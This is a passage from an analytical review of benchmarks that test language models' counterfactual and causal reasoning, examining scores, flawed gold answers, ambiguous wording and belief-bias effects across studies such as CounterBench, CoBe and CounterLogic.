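| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | not stated | 80.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | not stated | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | not stated | 83.6% |
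| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | not stated | 85.7% |

Many of the models were not answering at random, although Chen and colleagues describe most of the 2025 scores as no better than random guessing. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types, which guarantees exactly 50%. DeepSeek-V3 must have done nearly the same, because it scored 50.4%, 50.4%, 50.0% and 50.0% on those four types, and random guessing on 250 questions would typically miss 50% by about three points.

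These models may have had little chance to reason before answering. In the paper's example of a plain prompt, the whole reply to the Nuv question is "No". GPT-4o scored much higher, at 70.1%, on CLadder counterfactuals, where it was prompted to give its answer at the end. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the order of reasoning and answering is only one possible cause of the gap.

### Conflicting results from 2026

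In October 2026, two months after Wang and colleagues published their scores, Clarke and colleagues reported that every frontier model they tested on CounterBench scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The two results are unlikely to both describe what leading models can do under the same conditions.

Differences in the prompts might explain the different results. If Clarke and colleagues' models had to answer immediately and the others could reason first, the results would repeat the contrast between an instant "No" and a written calculation. Scores would also fall in a narrow band around 50% if each model gave nearly the same answer every time. Neither paper's main text describes its CounterBench prompt in enough detail to settle this.

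Four of the six percentages that Wang and colleagues report don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 1,200. Qwen3-Max's 76.74%, for example, falls between 920 correct answers (76.67%) and 921 (76.75%). Perhaps the models answered only part of the test, or replies that a program could not read weren't counted. If hard questions were more likely to be left out, the scores are too high.

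Even if the August scores are accurate, they don't rule out shortcuts. The random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder, with no CounterBench questions in its training data, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored slightly lower, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 scored less than a point higher. One likely clue is the wording of the rules. When every rule is a plain "X causes V", removing the first event makes the answer "no", so a "yes" usually requires a "not" or an "or" in the rules. A solver could get many questions right by looking for those words.

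### Are the gold answers right?

Some of the models' apparent errors could be errors in the tests. Shrestha and colleagues reprint a CLadder question about whether a person's choice between the stairs and the elevator harms penguins' survival by changing their mood. If the person takes the stairs, 57% of the penguins are happy, compared with 22% if the person takes the elevator. When the person takes the stairs, 60% of happy penguins die, compared with 28% of sad ones.

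The calculation keeps the death rates for the stairs and changes only the moods to what they would have been with the elevator. This is called the natural indirect effect:

Σ_v P(Y = 1 | X = 0, V = v) · [P(V = v | X = 1) − P(V = v | X = 0)] = (0.60 − 0.28) × (0.22 − 0.57) = −0.112

Here X = 1 is taking the elevator, V is the penguins' mood and Y = 1 is death. Taking the elevator makes fewer penguins happy, and happy penguins die more often, so the change in mood prevents deaths. The answer should be "no", but the gold answer is "yes". The gold answer would be correct if 60% and 28% were survival rates, so the template may have the wrong label. The solution printed with the question also reaches "yes", but its arithmetic doesn't follow its own formula. The graduate students' score of 94.8% suggests that such mistakes are uncommon.

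A more general problem with CounterBench is its use of the word "causes". In ordinary English, "rain causes wet grass" doesn't mean that the grass would be dry without rain, because someone might have turned on a sprinkler. Likewise, "Ziklo causes Blaf" means that Blaf occurs when Ziklo does, but not that Blaf occurs only when Ziklo does. The gold answer to the basic question depends on this extra assumption. Without it, the right answer is that we can't tell whether Lumbo would occur.

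The same is true of every question whose gold answer is "no", which is half the test. Rules that state only what is enough to produce an event can never imply that the event would not occur. A "yes" answer can still hold under such rules. In the Nuv question, even if Druk could occur without Nuv, Zimb would follow directly from Druk if Druk occurred and by way of Plog and Skrim if it didn't, so Wrox would occur either way.

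The question templates in the main text of *CounterBench* don't state the assumption. The full prompts in the appendix come closer by describing a self-contained world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships". CLadder uses the same sentence, including in a question about whether a room would be dark if nobody had blown out the candle. The sentence rules out the sprinkler and any other cause that the prompt doesn't list. It still doesn't say that an event occurs *only* if its listed cause does, or that events can't happen without a cause. Nuv has no listed cause, yet the question treats it as having occurred. Readers therefore have to infer what the test intends, though most probably would.

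Chen and colleagues sorted replies into "yes", "no" and "incomprehensible", and put ambiguous replies in the last group. A cautious model that said the answer was impossible to determine would therefore probably have received no credit. This might help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku scored only 28.4% on basic questions, far below chance, but frequent wrong answers could also explain the score.

The ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the near-chance scores, though. A model that took "causes" in the looser sense might always answer "yes", because the last event could still happen. Always answering "no" would be consistent with the test's assumption but would mean failing to apply the rules containing "not". The published accuracy figures don't show which answer the models favored, but the one plain reply the paper prints is a mistaken "No", which fits the second pattern. GPT-4o also rose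 from 52.8% to 75.8% with CausalCoT, which asks for the steps of the calculation without stating that effects need their causes. Those steps should not have helped so much if the wording had been the main obstacle.

The doctoral students' high score doesn't settle the question, because their practice examples and guidelines could have taught them the intended meaning. *CausalT5k* (2026) allows a third answer, "conditional", for counterfactuals that the stated facts leave open. One of its cases is overdetermination, in which two causes were each enough to produce the outcome. Testing the same models on a version of CounterBench in which each rule says "if and only if" would directly measure the effect of the wording.

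## At which step does the reasoning fail?

An overall score doesn't show why a model got a counterfactual question wrong. The model may have misread the causal rules, failed to infer hidden facts from the evidence (abduction), or made a mistake in the final calculation. Models had little trouble identifying the hypothetical change in a question in the one study that scores this step separately. Results differ across studies on which of the other steps is hardest, largely because most of the studies don't require abduction.

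### Tests that leave nothing to infer

Vashishtha and colleagues criticize CounterBench, among other tests, for making abduction unnecessary. According to Chen and colleagues, each CounterBench question comes from a deterministic causal model, in which the rules and starting conditions determine everything else. Some questions mention an observed event, but they only state that it occurred, so the language model has nothing to infer from it.

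Much of the criticized work uses altered examples to check for bias or robustness, and Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that it was never meant to study counterfactuals in the causal sense. Readers may mistake a high score for evidence that a model can infer hidden circumstances.

Later papers still leave out abduction. *Better Think Thrice* describes answering a counterfactual question as interpreting the changed premise and then inferring its consequence. One of its examples starts from the question of whether 6 is divisible by 2, which involves no past event or hidden information.

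*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which covers models that simulate how an environment changes, treats abduction as essential. Suppose a car approaches a junction in two believable simulations, and the driver brakes in only one. If the road is also wet in only one, comparing them tells us little about the effect of braking. Without a sound estimate of such hidden factors, a supposed counterfactual is, according to the paper, only "conditional generation with causal language attached".

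### Inferring a hidden number from a program's output

To make abduction necessary, Vashishtha and colleagues wrote short programs with a hidden input. In one of them, r is a whole number from 2 to 8 that the model doesn't see, and the program works like this:

```
if x > 15:
    if r < 5:  return x + r
    else:      return r * x
else:
    return r - x
```

Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. What would it have returned if x had been 10 and r had stayed the same?

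1. Abduction: x was above 15, so the result was either 20 + r or 20r. No whole number makes 20r equal 23, so 20 + r = 23 and r = 3.
2. Intervention: set x to 10 and keep r at 3.
3. Prediction: 10 is not above 15, so the program returns 3 − 10 = −7.

If the prompt states that r is 3, a solver can compute 3 − 10 directly and ignore the 23. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore gave models each problem in two versions, one with r hidden and one with r revealed. The difference between the two scores is meant to show how much the need for abduction lowers performance.

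Often more than one value of r fits the observation. Suppose the same program returned only the remainder after dividing its result by 5, and that the remainder was 0 when x was 20. This rules out 2, 3 and 4 for r, which would have left remainders of 2, 3 and 4. Any r from 5 to 8 fits, because the result is then 20r, which is divisible by 5. With x at 10, those four values give results of −5, −4, −3 and −2, which leave remainders of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in Python, so all four remainders are valid answers.

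A model that answers only "0" gets nothing on exact match, which here requires the complete set. For F1, everything it listed is correct (a precision of 1), but it found only a quarter of the valid answers (a recall of 0.25):

F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

### What hiding the number costs

The October 2025 study used four sets of programs. The first has simple if-else branches like those above, and the second has longer programs with more branches inside branches. The third hides three numbers instead of one, and the fourth uses "while" loops, which repeat a calculation until a condition fails. The table gives exact-match scores with the numbers hidden.

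| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

With the numbers revealed, reasoning models such as o4-mini were almost perfect. Vashishtha and colleagues put the drop at 25 to 40% for leading models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. That range can't apply to every set, since o4-mini still scored 90.2% on the longer branches, a drop of less than 10 points. It is more plausible as an average, because o4-mini averages 71% across the four sets.

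The paper's text also describes reasoning models as scoring "less than half" on the counterfactual versions, which is too harsh. In its table, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, the two reasoning models named in the text, fall below half only with three hidden numbers.

F1 scores show that some failures were partial. On the simple branches, o4-mini scored 91.1% on F1 against 76.2% on exact match, and GPT-4o scored 50.6% against 25.6%, so both models must often have found some valid answers and missed others. On while loops, GPT-4o scored only 10.5% on F1, so most of its answers there were wrong.

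These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. The prompt also tells the model to reason without running the code, whereas an AI coding agent could try every value of r almost instantly.

### Is abduction the only difference?

Besides making the model infer r, hiding it can change the required answer from a single number to every number that could be right. A model that infers one suitable r and stops there will then fail on exact match, so part of the measured drop reflects incomplete lists of answers.

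The set with three hidden numbers has a further problem, because the example prompt in the paper doesn't indicate how large those numbers can be, and the complete list of answers can depend on their range. Suppose a program that returns x × r₁ + r₂ returned 23 when x was 10. If both hidden numbers are between 1 and 9, only r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3 fit, and the answer for x = 20 is 43. If they can be as large as 20, r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 13 also fit, and 33 is also valid. A model that searched the wrong range would lose the point even if its reasoning was sound. This may partly explain why o4-mini did so much worse on this set than on the other three.

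Vashishtha and colleagues also wrote word problems with a hidden quantity, which allow a clearer comparison when only one answer is possible. In one, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is how much 11 would have cost.

The discounted price of six trays is 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88. The remaining $3.00 must be fees, at $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays would have cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

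| Model | Fee or other quantity revealed | Hidden | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 68.6% | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 39.0% | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.5% | 73.1% | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.3% | 60.7% | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1% | 82.2% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.7% | 73.1% | 6.6 |

All eight models in the comparison (the other two are smaller Qwen models) did worse when the quantity was hidden, so having to do abduction does hurt performance. The drop was 7 to 25 points, which is smaller than the headline figure for code.

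Even here, some problems can be solved without the abduction step. Every cost in Ravi's order is proportional to the number of trays, so a solver can divide $353.88 by 6, multiply by 11 and get $648.78 without working out the fee. This method would fail if the $3.00 were a flat delivery charge, because 11 trays would then have cost $646.28. The study includes both proportional and flat hidden charges.

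### Three ways of avoiding the inference

Vashishtha and colleagues read through the models' written reasoning on the code problems and describe three recurring patterns of failure.

- Some answers try one value of r after another until something fits.
- Others pick a value, such as r = 3, on the grounds that the problem would otherwise be too complex.
- A third group divides the problem into more and more cases, many of them unnecessary, and goes around in circles.

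Picking a value is a failure of abduction because the model ignores the observation and answers a question about some other run of the program. Trying values in turn is less clearly a failure. In one of the printed while-loop problems, the loop runs x times and keeps two running totals. Each pass adds r and the pass number to the first total, then subtracts 5 if the first total is larger than the second. The program returned 36 when x was 10, and the question is what it would have returned when x was 8.

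No simple equation gives r, because r determines which passes subtract 5. But r = 8 would have returned 35, r = 9 returns 36, and r = 10 would have returned 37. So r is 9, and with eight passes the program would have returned 23. Testing candidate values like this is a sound way to infer a hidden number. It also matches how *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning, divides such reasoning into generating hypotheses and selecting among them.

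The researchers had o4-mini rate each piece of reasoning from 1 to 5 for planning and, separately, for the accuracy of its calculations. The planning rating measured whether the reasoning worked backward to r and then forward to the new result. Larger Qwen2.5 models consistently got higher ratings for calculation but not for planning. The 7-billion-parameter model got higher planning ratings than the 32-billion one on three of the four sets, and than the 72-billion one on two.

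However, under the rating instructions, an answer gets the lowest planning score if it starts by trying values of r without first using x and y to narrow them down. A larger model that found the right value this way could therefore get a low planning score. The ratings show that bigger models did not use the preferred method more often, but not that they failed to perform abduction.

The larger models were only slightly more accurate, with exact match on the simple branches rising from 13.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 20.3% for the 72-billion one. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion model to 67.8% on the same set, so the weakness is not a fixed limit of small models.

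### Scoring each stage with the earlier ones supplied

In a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Yang and colleagues divided the task into four stages and scored each one separately. At each stage, they gave the model the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that an early mistake could not affect later scores.

Their tutoring example shows what the stages involve:

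1. Identify the variables. Tutoring is the cause of interest, household income is a background condition, weekly study time is the mediator (the link through which tutoring affects the result), and the exam score is the outcome.
2. Draw the causal graph that connects them.
3. Identify the intervention, which here is giving the student tutoring.
4. Work out the new mediator and the new outcome.

The researchers applied this to 11 existing datasets, which include everyday what-if questions, arithmetic in unusual number bases, computer code, and questions about images. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

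Models drew the graph easily, with F1 mostly above 0.9, and generally identified the intervention accurately. The first and last stages were harder. The table gives F1 scores for the everyday questions in CRASS and for Open-Critic, a code dataset.

| Dataset and model | Actual mediator (stage 1) | Actual outcome (stage 1) | New mediator (stage 4) | New outcome (stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS, GPT-5 | 87.4% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
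| CRASS, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.1% | 81.6% | 81.7% | 75.2% |
| CRASS, Llama 4 Scout | 81.2% | 87.4% | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Open-Critic, GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.6% | 75.3% | 69.4% |
| Open-Critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.3% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 47.3% |
| Open-Critic, Llama 4 Scout | 64.7% | 69.0% | 45.8% | 39.2% |

GPT-4 scored 92% on CRASS in 2023, when it chose from a list of options. GPT-5 scored 88.0% but had to name the outcome itself, so its lower score doesn't mean it did worse.

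Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify variables, especially mediators that the text doesn't mention, and to follow a causal chain to its outcome. On every dataset, every model scores lower on the new outcome than on the new mediator, which is what we would expect if errors build up along the chain.

Which stage is worse depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout's scores drop sharply at stage 4. GPT-5 is better at naming the new mediator than the actual one on all 11 datasets, probably because it already has the actual one by then. For example, changing "the lock opens" to "the lock stays shut" is easier than identifying that the gold answer is about a lock.

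One CRASS question asks what would have happened if a woman had not opened a treasure chest. Yang and colleagues list the release of the lock as the mediator, and "key possession" and "physical capability" as background conditions. The question mentions none of these. Naming the lifting of the lid as the mediator would make as much sense, but a model that did so would not match the gold answer.

In another of their examples, a person collapses while running a marathon. The researchers treat "overexertion" as a mistake because the text doesn't directly support it, but the text doesn't support the gold mediator, dehydration, either. In a dataset about word order, two of the printed labels appear to be swapped. The mediator given for "Tim saw Lucas" is "SOV reordering", though the sentence is in subject-verb-object order.

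So some of the difficulty with mediators lies in guessing a label. The high scores for drawing graphs are also less impressive than they look, because the gold graph has the same arrows in all the printed examples of actual events. The background conditions point to everything else, the cause points to the mediator and the outcome, and the mediator points to the outcome. Once a model has identified each variable's role, it only has to fill in this template.

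The study's equations, as in the tutoring example, have no unobserved term, so none of the four stages is abduction in Pearl's sense. The study can find weaknesses in identifying variables and predicting outcomes, but it can't show whether abduction is weaker than either.

### Changing too much of the story

In CounterBench and the code problems, the rules determine which facts depend on the change. Ordinary text seldom makes this clear, so a model has to infer what stays the same. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to rewrite 2,377 short scenarios to show what would have happened if some event had been different.

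The test is meant to separate counterfactual edits from rewrites that only find a story to fit the new condition. For example, if Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, a counterfactual edit in which he did not shoot President Kennedy would have Kennedy survive that day. The other kind of rewrite treats the condition as something we have learned about the actual event. We still know that Kennedy was killed, so if Oswald did not shoot him, we should conclude that someone else did.

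Let A = 1 mean that Oswald shoots, B = 0 that Kennedy dies, and C = 0 that nobody else shoots. The counterfactual edit starts from what happened and then prevents Oswald's shot, so it draws a text T from P(T_{A=0} | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0). The other kind of edit assumes that Oswald doesn't shoot and that Kennedy dies. It draws T from P(T | A = 0, B = 0), which allows C to change.

In one scenario, Professor Vance has noticed that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to his observatory. Last night he drove in silence, and clouds hid a comet. The question is what would have happened if he had listened to classical music. The clouds should still be there, since music doesn't affect the weather, but Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted a clear sky and a brilliant view.

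The leading models passed only about half of the test. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%, compared with 48.5% for the much smaller Gemma 27B. A rewrite fails if it contains any of five kinds of error:

- changing an event that doesn't depend on the edit
- leaving an event unchanged when it does depend on the edit
- using the wrong connecting word, such as "because of" instead of "despite"
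- moving a quantity in the wrong direction
- changing an unstated background fact

The first kind of mistake was the most common, and the last is the closest to a failure of abduction. In one example, Sato walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 a.m., facing the sun. Llama 3 8B moved the walk to 6 p.m. but still had her facing the sun, which should have been setting behind her. The leading models made fewer mistakes of this kind than the small ones, although Claude did worse than the other two leading models.

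The result about changing too much needs careful interpretation because the test counts backtracking as an error. In one scenario, an exceptionally high carbon content made steel brittle, so it fractured during forging. The task is to rewrite the text as if the steel had not fractured. Claude Opus 4.7 backtracked by giving the steel a normal carbon content. The sample answer keeps the high carbon content and the brittleness and adds that the steel did not fracture "despite this".

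Under Pearl's convention, the sample answer is right because an intervention leaves earlier events unchanged. But an ordinary reader who hears "if the steel had not fractured" may well look for a reason it didn't, and nothing in the request rules this out. Raghavan and colleagues phrased each request in three ways and found almost no difference in the scores, which they take as evidence that models understood the question. But all three phrasings omit the convention, so they could all lead to the same misreading.

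Some gold answers are also doubtful. In another scenario, someone mentions that parking near a temple fills up early, and the narrator leaves home before sunrise. When told instead that parking was plentiful, GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise. This counts as wrong on the test because the ceremony was in the morning, but many readers would take the warning about parking as the reason for leaving so early.

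The grading is also strict. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every rewrite, including its own. Raghavan and colleagues compared its grades with those of three human experts on 100 rewrites, and it agreed with the majority on 77. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, Claude rejected a rewrite that most of the experts accepted. These figures imply that the experts passed 67 of the rewrites and Claude passed 48. If the same error rates applied to GPT-5.4 Pro, experts would accept about 71% of its rewrites, compared with the 55.7% that Claude accepted. Raghavan and colleagues defend the stricter grades because some rewrites contained grammatical slips or needed specialist knowledge that the experts may have lacked.

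### Do the studies agree?

CounterBench seems at first to contradict the claim that abduction is the weak step. Chen and colleagues sorted the errors models made when prompted for the steps of a causal calculation. They found that 86% were errors of inference, in which the model identified the rules correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about the final event. In another 12%, the model misread the causal rules or the stated facts. In the remaining 2%, it worked out the right result and then gave a contradictory answer.

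"Inference" here covers everything between reading the rules and stating the answer. The questions leave no hidden facts to infer, so the errors don't measure how well the models perform abduction. Most are mistakes in applying the rules forward, which is the prediction step.

In the code problems, by contrast, reasoning models predicted almost perfectly once they knew r. The difference may be due to the models, since Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and others of that generation, which did not reason at length before answering. Reasoning models may have largely overcome the difficulty of following exact rules forward, at least for short programs. GPT-5's lower scores on the last of Yang and colleagues' stages suggest that prediction is still hard when the rules are not exact and the model has to supply some of them from its own knowledge.

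Raghavan and colleagues point to a different weakness, in deciding what the counterfactual change leaves unaffected. As in the worst failures on the code problems, the model replaces a fact about the actual case with something more convenient, and so answers a question about a different case. One model assumes r = 3 without checking it against the output, and another gives Professor Vance a clear sky.

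## What happens when the premise contradicts what the model knows?

Many models do worse when a premise contradicts what they have learned, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. In 2025, GPT-5 scored close to chance on short cause-and-effect questions whose premises contradicted common knowledge, although some of the intended answers are debatable. On logic puzzles with clearer answers, two reasoning models from early 2025 did almost as well with false content as with true.

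### Overriding one fact and keeping the rest

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use the question "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" to separate two things a model has to do. It must override the stored fact that Paris is in France, which they call contextual override, but still retrieve the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which they call selective retrieval.

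A model can fail in two opposite ways. It can ignore a premise that puts the Eiffel Tower in another country and still answer "France". It can also apply a premise to things that don't depend on it. For example, it might answer "Canada" when asked where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada.

A tester needs both the Paris question and the New York question to detect a model that follows premises too far. On the Paris question, a model that just repeats the country named in the premise will answer "Italy", which is the gold answer.

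Even the answer "Italy" depends on what we hold fixed. France built the Eiffel Tower for the world's fair it held in 1889, so an Italian Paris might never have had the tower. To reach the gold answer, we have to assume that the city moves with everything in it. Most readers would probably assume this too, but it isn't stated in the premise.

### Premises that agree, add or contradict

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking), the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. In each prompt, they asked the model to assume that one event causes another and then asked a yes/no question about cause and effect. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

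| The premise | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. | Does excessive rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% or more |
| adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | about 60 to 75% |
| contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% |
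| is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and almost perfect for GPT-5 |

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step did not raise its accuracy above these ranges. Fine-tuning it on 160 examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added something new, but barely helped when the premise contradicted stored knowledge.

A score near 50% doesn't show whether the models ignored the contradictory premises. A model that ignored every premise would score 0% if each premise reversed the right answer, but about 50% if half of the questions had the same answer with or without the premise. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as switching between stored facts and the premise, which would also produce a score in the middle. Their paper doesn't give the balance of answers or the number of questions.

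The gold answers are also less certain than they look. In the cactus question, the intended reasoning is presumably that rain expands deserts and deserts favor cacti, so the answer is "yes". However, too much water rots a cactus's roots, and the premise doesn't rule that out. Larger deserts don't always mean more cacti either, since the Sahara has no native ones. A model could also answer "yes" without using the premise, by reasoning that plants need water.

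Yamin and colleagues describe a contradictory premise as replacing a link in the model's stored network of causes. But the prompt includes only an instruction to assume the new link, not which of rain's usual effects to drop.

The same difficulty can arise in any question built this way. The researchers created contradictory premises by asking a language model for effects opposite to the normal ones, such as obesity causing weight loss. Suppose the question is then whether obesity improves health. Weight loss often improves health, but obesity might still strain the heart, so the overall effect is unclear. The gold answer would be "yes" only if we follow the chain from obesity to weight loss to health and ignore every other effect.

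### Separating logic from belief

Logic puzzles avoid much of this ambiguity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not anyone believes the conclusion. The four combinations below follow examples from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025).

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
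|---|---|---|
| Valid | Birds all have feathers, and robins are birds, so robins have feathers. | Mammals all walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk. |
| Invalid | Flowers all need water, and so do roses, so roses are flowers. | Insects all need oxygen, and so do mice, so mice are insects. |

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, built a benchmark called CounterLogic on this pattern. They used nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, to form true statements ("All cats are felines") and false ones ("All felines are cats"), which a program inserts into nine forms of argument. Of the 1,800 resulting problems, half are valid, and half have believable content. Because the two properties vary independently, a model that accepted every believable conclusion and rejected all others would score only 50%.

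The researchers tested 11 models on CounterLogic and five other datasets. Average accuracy fell from 72% with believable content to 58% with unbelievable content. Both figures cover only valid arguments, so the drop means that models wrongly rejected valid arguments more often when the conclusions were unbelievable. The table compares the average of all 11 models with o3-mini, a reasoning model.

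| Dataset | Who judged believability | Average, believable | Average, unbelievable | o3-mini, believable | o3-mini, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | dataset | 95.7% | 68.5% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| CounterLogic | dataset | 75.6% | 71.3% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| LogicBench (formal logic in everyday language) | models | 81.5% | 63.7% | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| FOLIO (longer deductions) | models | 88.5% | 73.1% | 90.9% | 76.1% |
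| KNOT, implicit conflict (altered passages) | models | 32.3% | 19.1% | 35.2% | 16.9% |
| KNOT, explicit conflict (altered passages) | models | 58.9% | 54.7% | 60.5% | 56.2% |

The first two rows are the most informative. Joishy and colleagues had no record of which conclusions were believable in the other four datasets, so they asked the models and sorted the questions by their answers. The two groups may therefore differ in difficulty as well as believability. They also differed in size in KNOT, which had about 15 unbelievable items for each believable one.

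On the two datasets with reliable labels, the average gap was 27 points for syllogisms and 4 for CounterLogic. Some models had far larger gaps than average. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accepted 87.9% of valid syllogisms when the conclusion was believable and 28.0% when it was not. The reasoning model o3-mini had no gap on syllogisms, and the other reasoning model, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, had a gap of one point. On CounterLogic, their gaps were 2 and 4 points, respectively.

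All 11 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the overall drop from 72% to 58% mostly reflects models that did not reason at length before answering.

### Negation and longer chains

Within CounterLogic, the gap depended strongly on the form of the argument. It was very small for the simplest form, "if p then q; p; therefore q", but exceeded 30 points for two forms that involve negation. One of these is "p or q; not p; therefore q", as in "either pines are trees or some cats are not felines; pines are not trees; therefore some cats are not felines". This argument is valid, but following it means accepting a false premise and then a false conclusion.

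The other form with a large gap is the longer "if p then q; if r then s; q or s is false; therefore p or r is false". Joishy and colleagues conclude that negation makes it harder for a model to set aside what it knows.

They also say the drop affects all nine forms, which is hard to reconcile with their averages. Each form makes up a ninth of the test, so two gaps above 30 points would alone produce an average gap of almost 7. The actual average gap is about 4, so the models must have done slightly better with unbelievable content, on average, across the other seven forms.

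Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap, which was about 6 points before the researchers added any steps. They lengthened an argument by replacing "if p then q" with "if p then x; if x then q", or with a longer series. They infer that the problem is the initial conflict with stored knowledge rather than the length of the deduction. However, every statement they inserted was true, so the experiment leaves open whether several contradictions in one argument would widen the gap more than one does.

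### Is this the same as human belief bias?

People also tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, even when the logic is bad, and to reject a good argument if they find its conclusion absurd. Psychologists call this belief bias, and Evans, Barston and Pollard described it in a 1983 study.

Poddar and colleagues looked for the same tendency in 14 models in December 2025, using 160 syllogisms. On average, the models' accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher on problems where logic and belief agreed than on problems where they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for a weak one.

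But the large differences may not reflect belief, because half of the problems use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the researchers classified the conclusions of those problems as unbelievable. The totals they report imply the following numbers of problems.

| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A model that answered "incorrect" to every problem without reading the argument would get 64 of the 82 problems right where logic and belief agree (78%) and 20 of the 78 right where they conflict (26%). Its "belief bias" would be 52 points, more than that of any model in the study, even though its answers would not depend on whether the conclusions were believable. A weak model that usually answers "incorrect" would look biased for the same reason. The small differences for the best models are easier to interpret, because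 a model that rejected most arguments could not have achieved them.

Models and people both make more mistakes when logic and belief conflict, but neither study gave people the same problems, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared. The causes may also differ, though a person short of time may judge the conclusion instead of checking the argument, and a model that has to answer immediately could do something similar. Reasoning before answering seems to help in a related task. *DERELAB (2026)* tested whether models hold on to an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. They did so to a statistically significant degree in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but Qwen3-32B's thinking mode suppressed the effect.

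### Passages with altered facts

Researchers can also create a conflict by altering the evidence a model reads. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced names and other key details in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. Each question takes two to four steps to answer. For example, the model has to find which coach of a national basketball team was born in 1997 and then which position that coach played. The researchers prompted models to answer only from the passage.

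On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on unaltered Wikipedia passages, GPT-4 got 69.9% exact match and o1-preview got 72.2%. On two-step questions about rewritten passages, GPT-4 got 53.1% and o1-preview got 59.4%. With four steps, the scores fell to 42.3% for GPT-4 and 50.7% for o1-preview.

GPT-4 sometimes reached the correct final answer despite getting an intermediate step wrong. In a separate analysis of the two-step questions, it answered 44.3% correctly, but in almost a fifth of those cases it got at least one of the intermediate questions wrong.

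Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, object that the original and rewritten passages in *CofCA* came with different questions, so the new questions may simply have been harder. A smaller experiment in *CofCA* supports their suspicion, because GPT-4's score fell by only 8 points on rewritten passages from HotpotQA itself, about half the drop in the main comparison.

*MemoReason*, published in September 2026, fixes this by asking the same question about a real passage and an invented copy. Its 100 passages cover famous subjects such as the Apollo program. To make each copy, the researchers replaced the names, numbers and dates, following rules that kept the story coherent, so parts still added up to their totals and events stayed in order.

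Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine models tested, scored 95.7% on the real passages and 92.3% on the invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Familiar content therefore helps, but much less than the main comparison in *CofCA* suggested.

An entirely invented passage is unfamiliar to a model but contradicts little of what it knows. A passage that keeps Neil Armstrong's name but sends him on an invented mission creates a stronger conflict. Tighidet and colleagues created passages like this by replacing only some of the details. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose toward half, then partly recovered as the passages became wholly fictional.

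Only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about wholly invented passages were true in the real world, so the models evidently didn't usually err by ignoring the passage and reciting a stored answer. But these passages contain little to bring the real answer to mind, so the rate could be higher for mixed passages.

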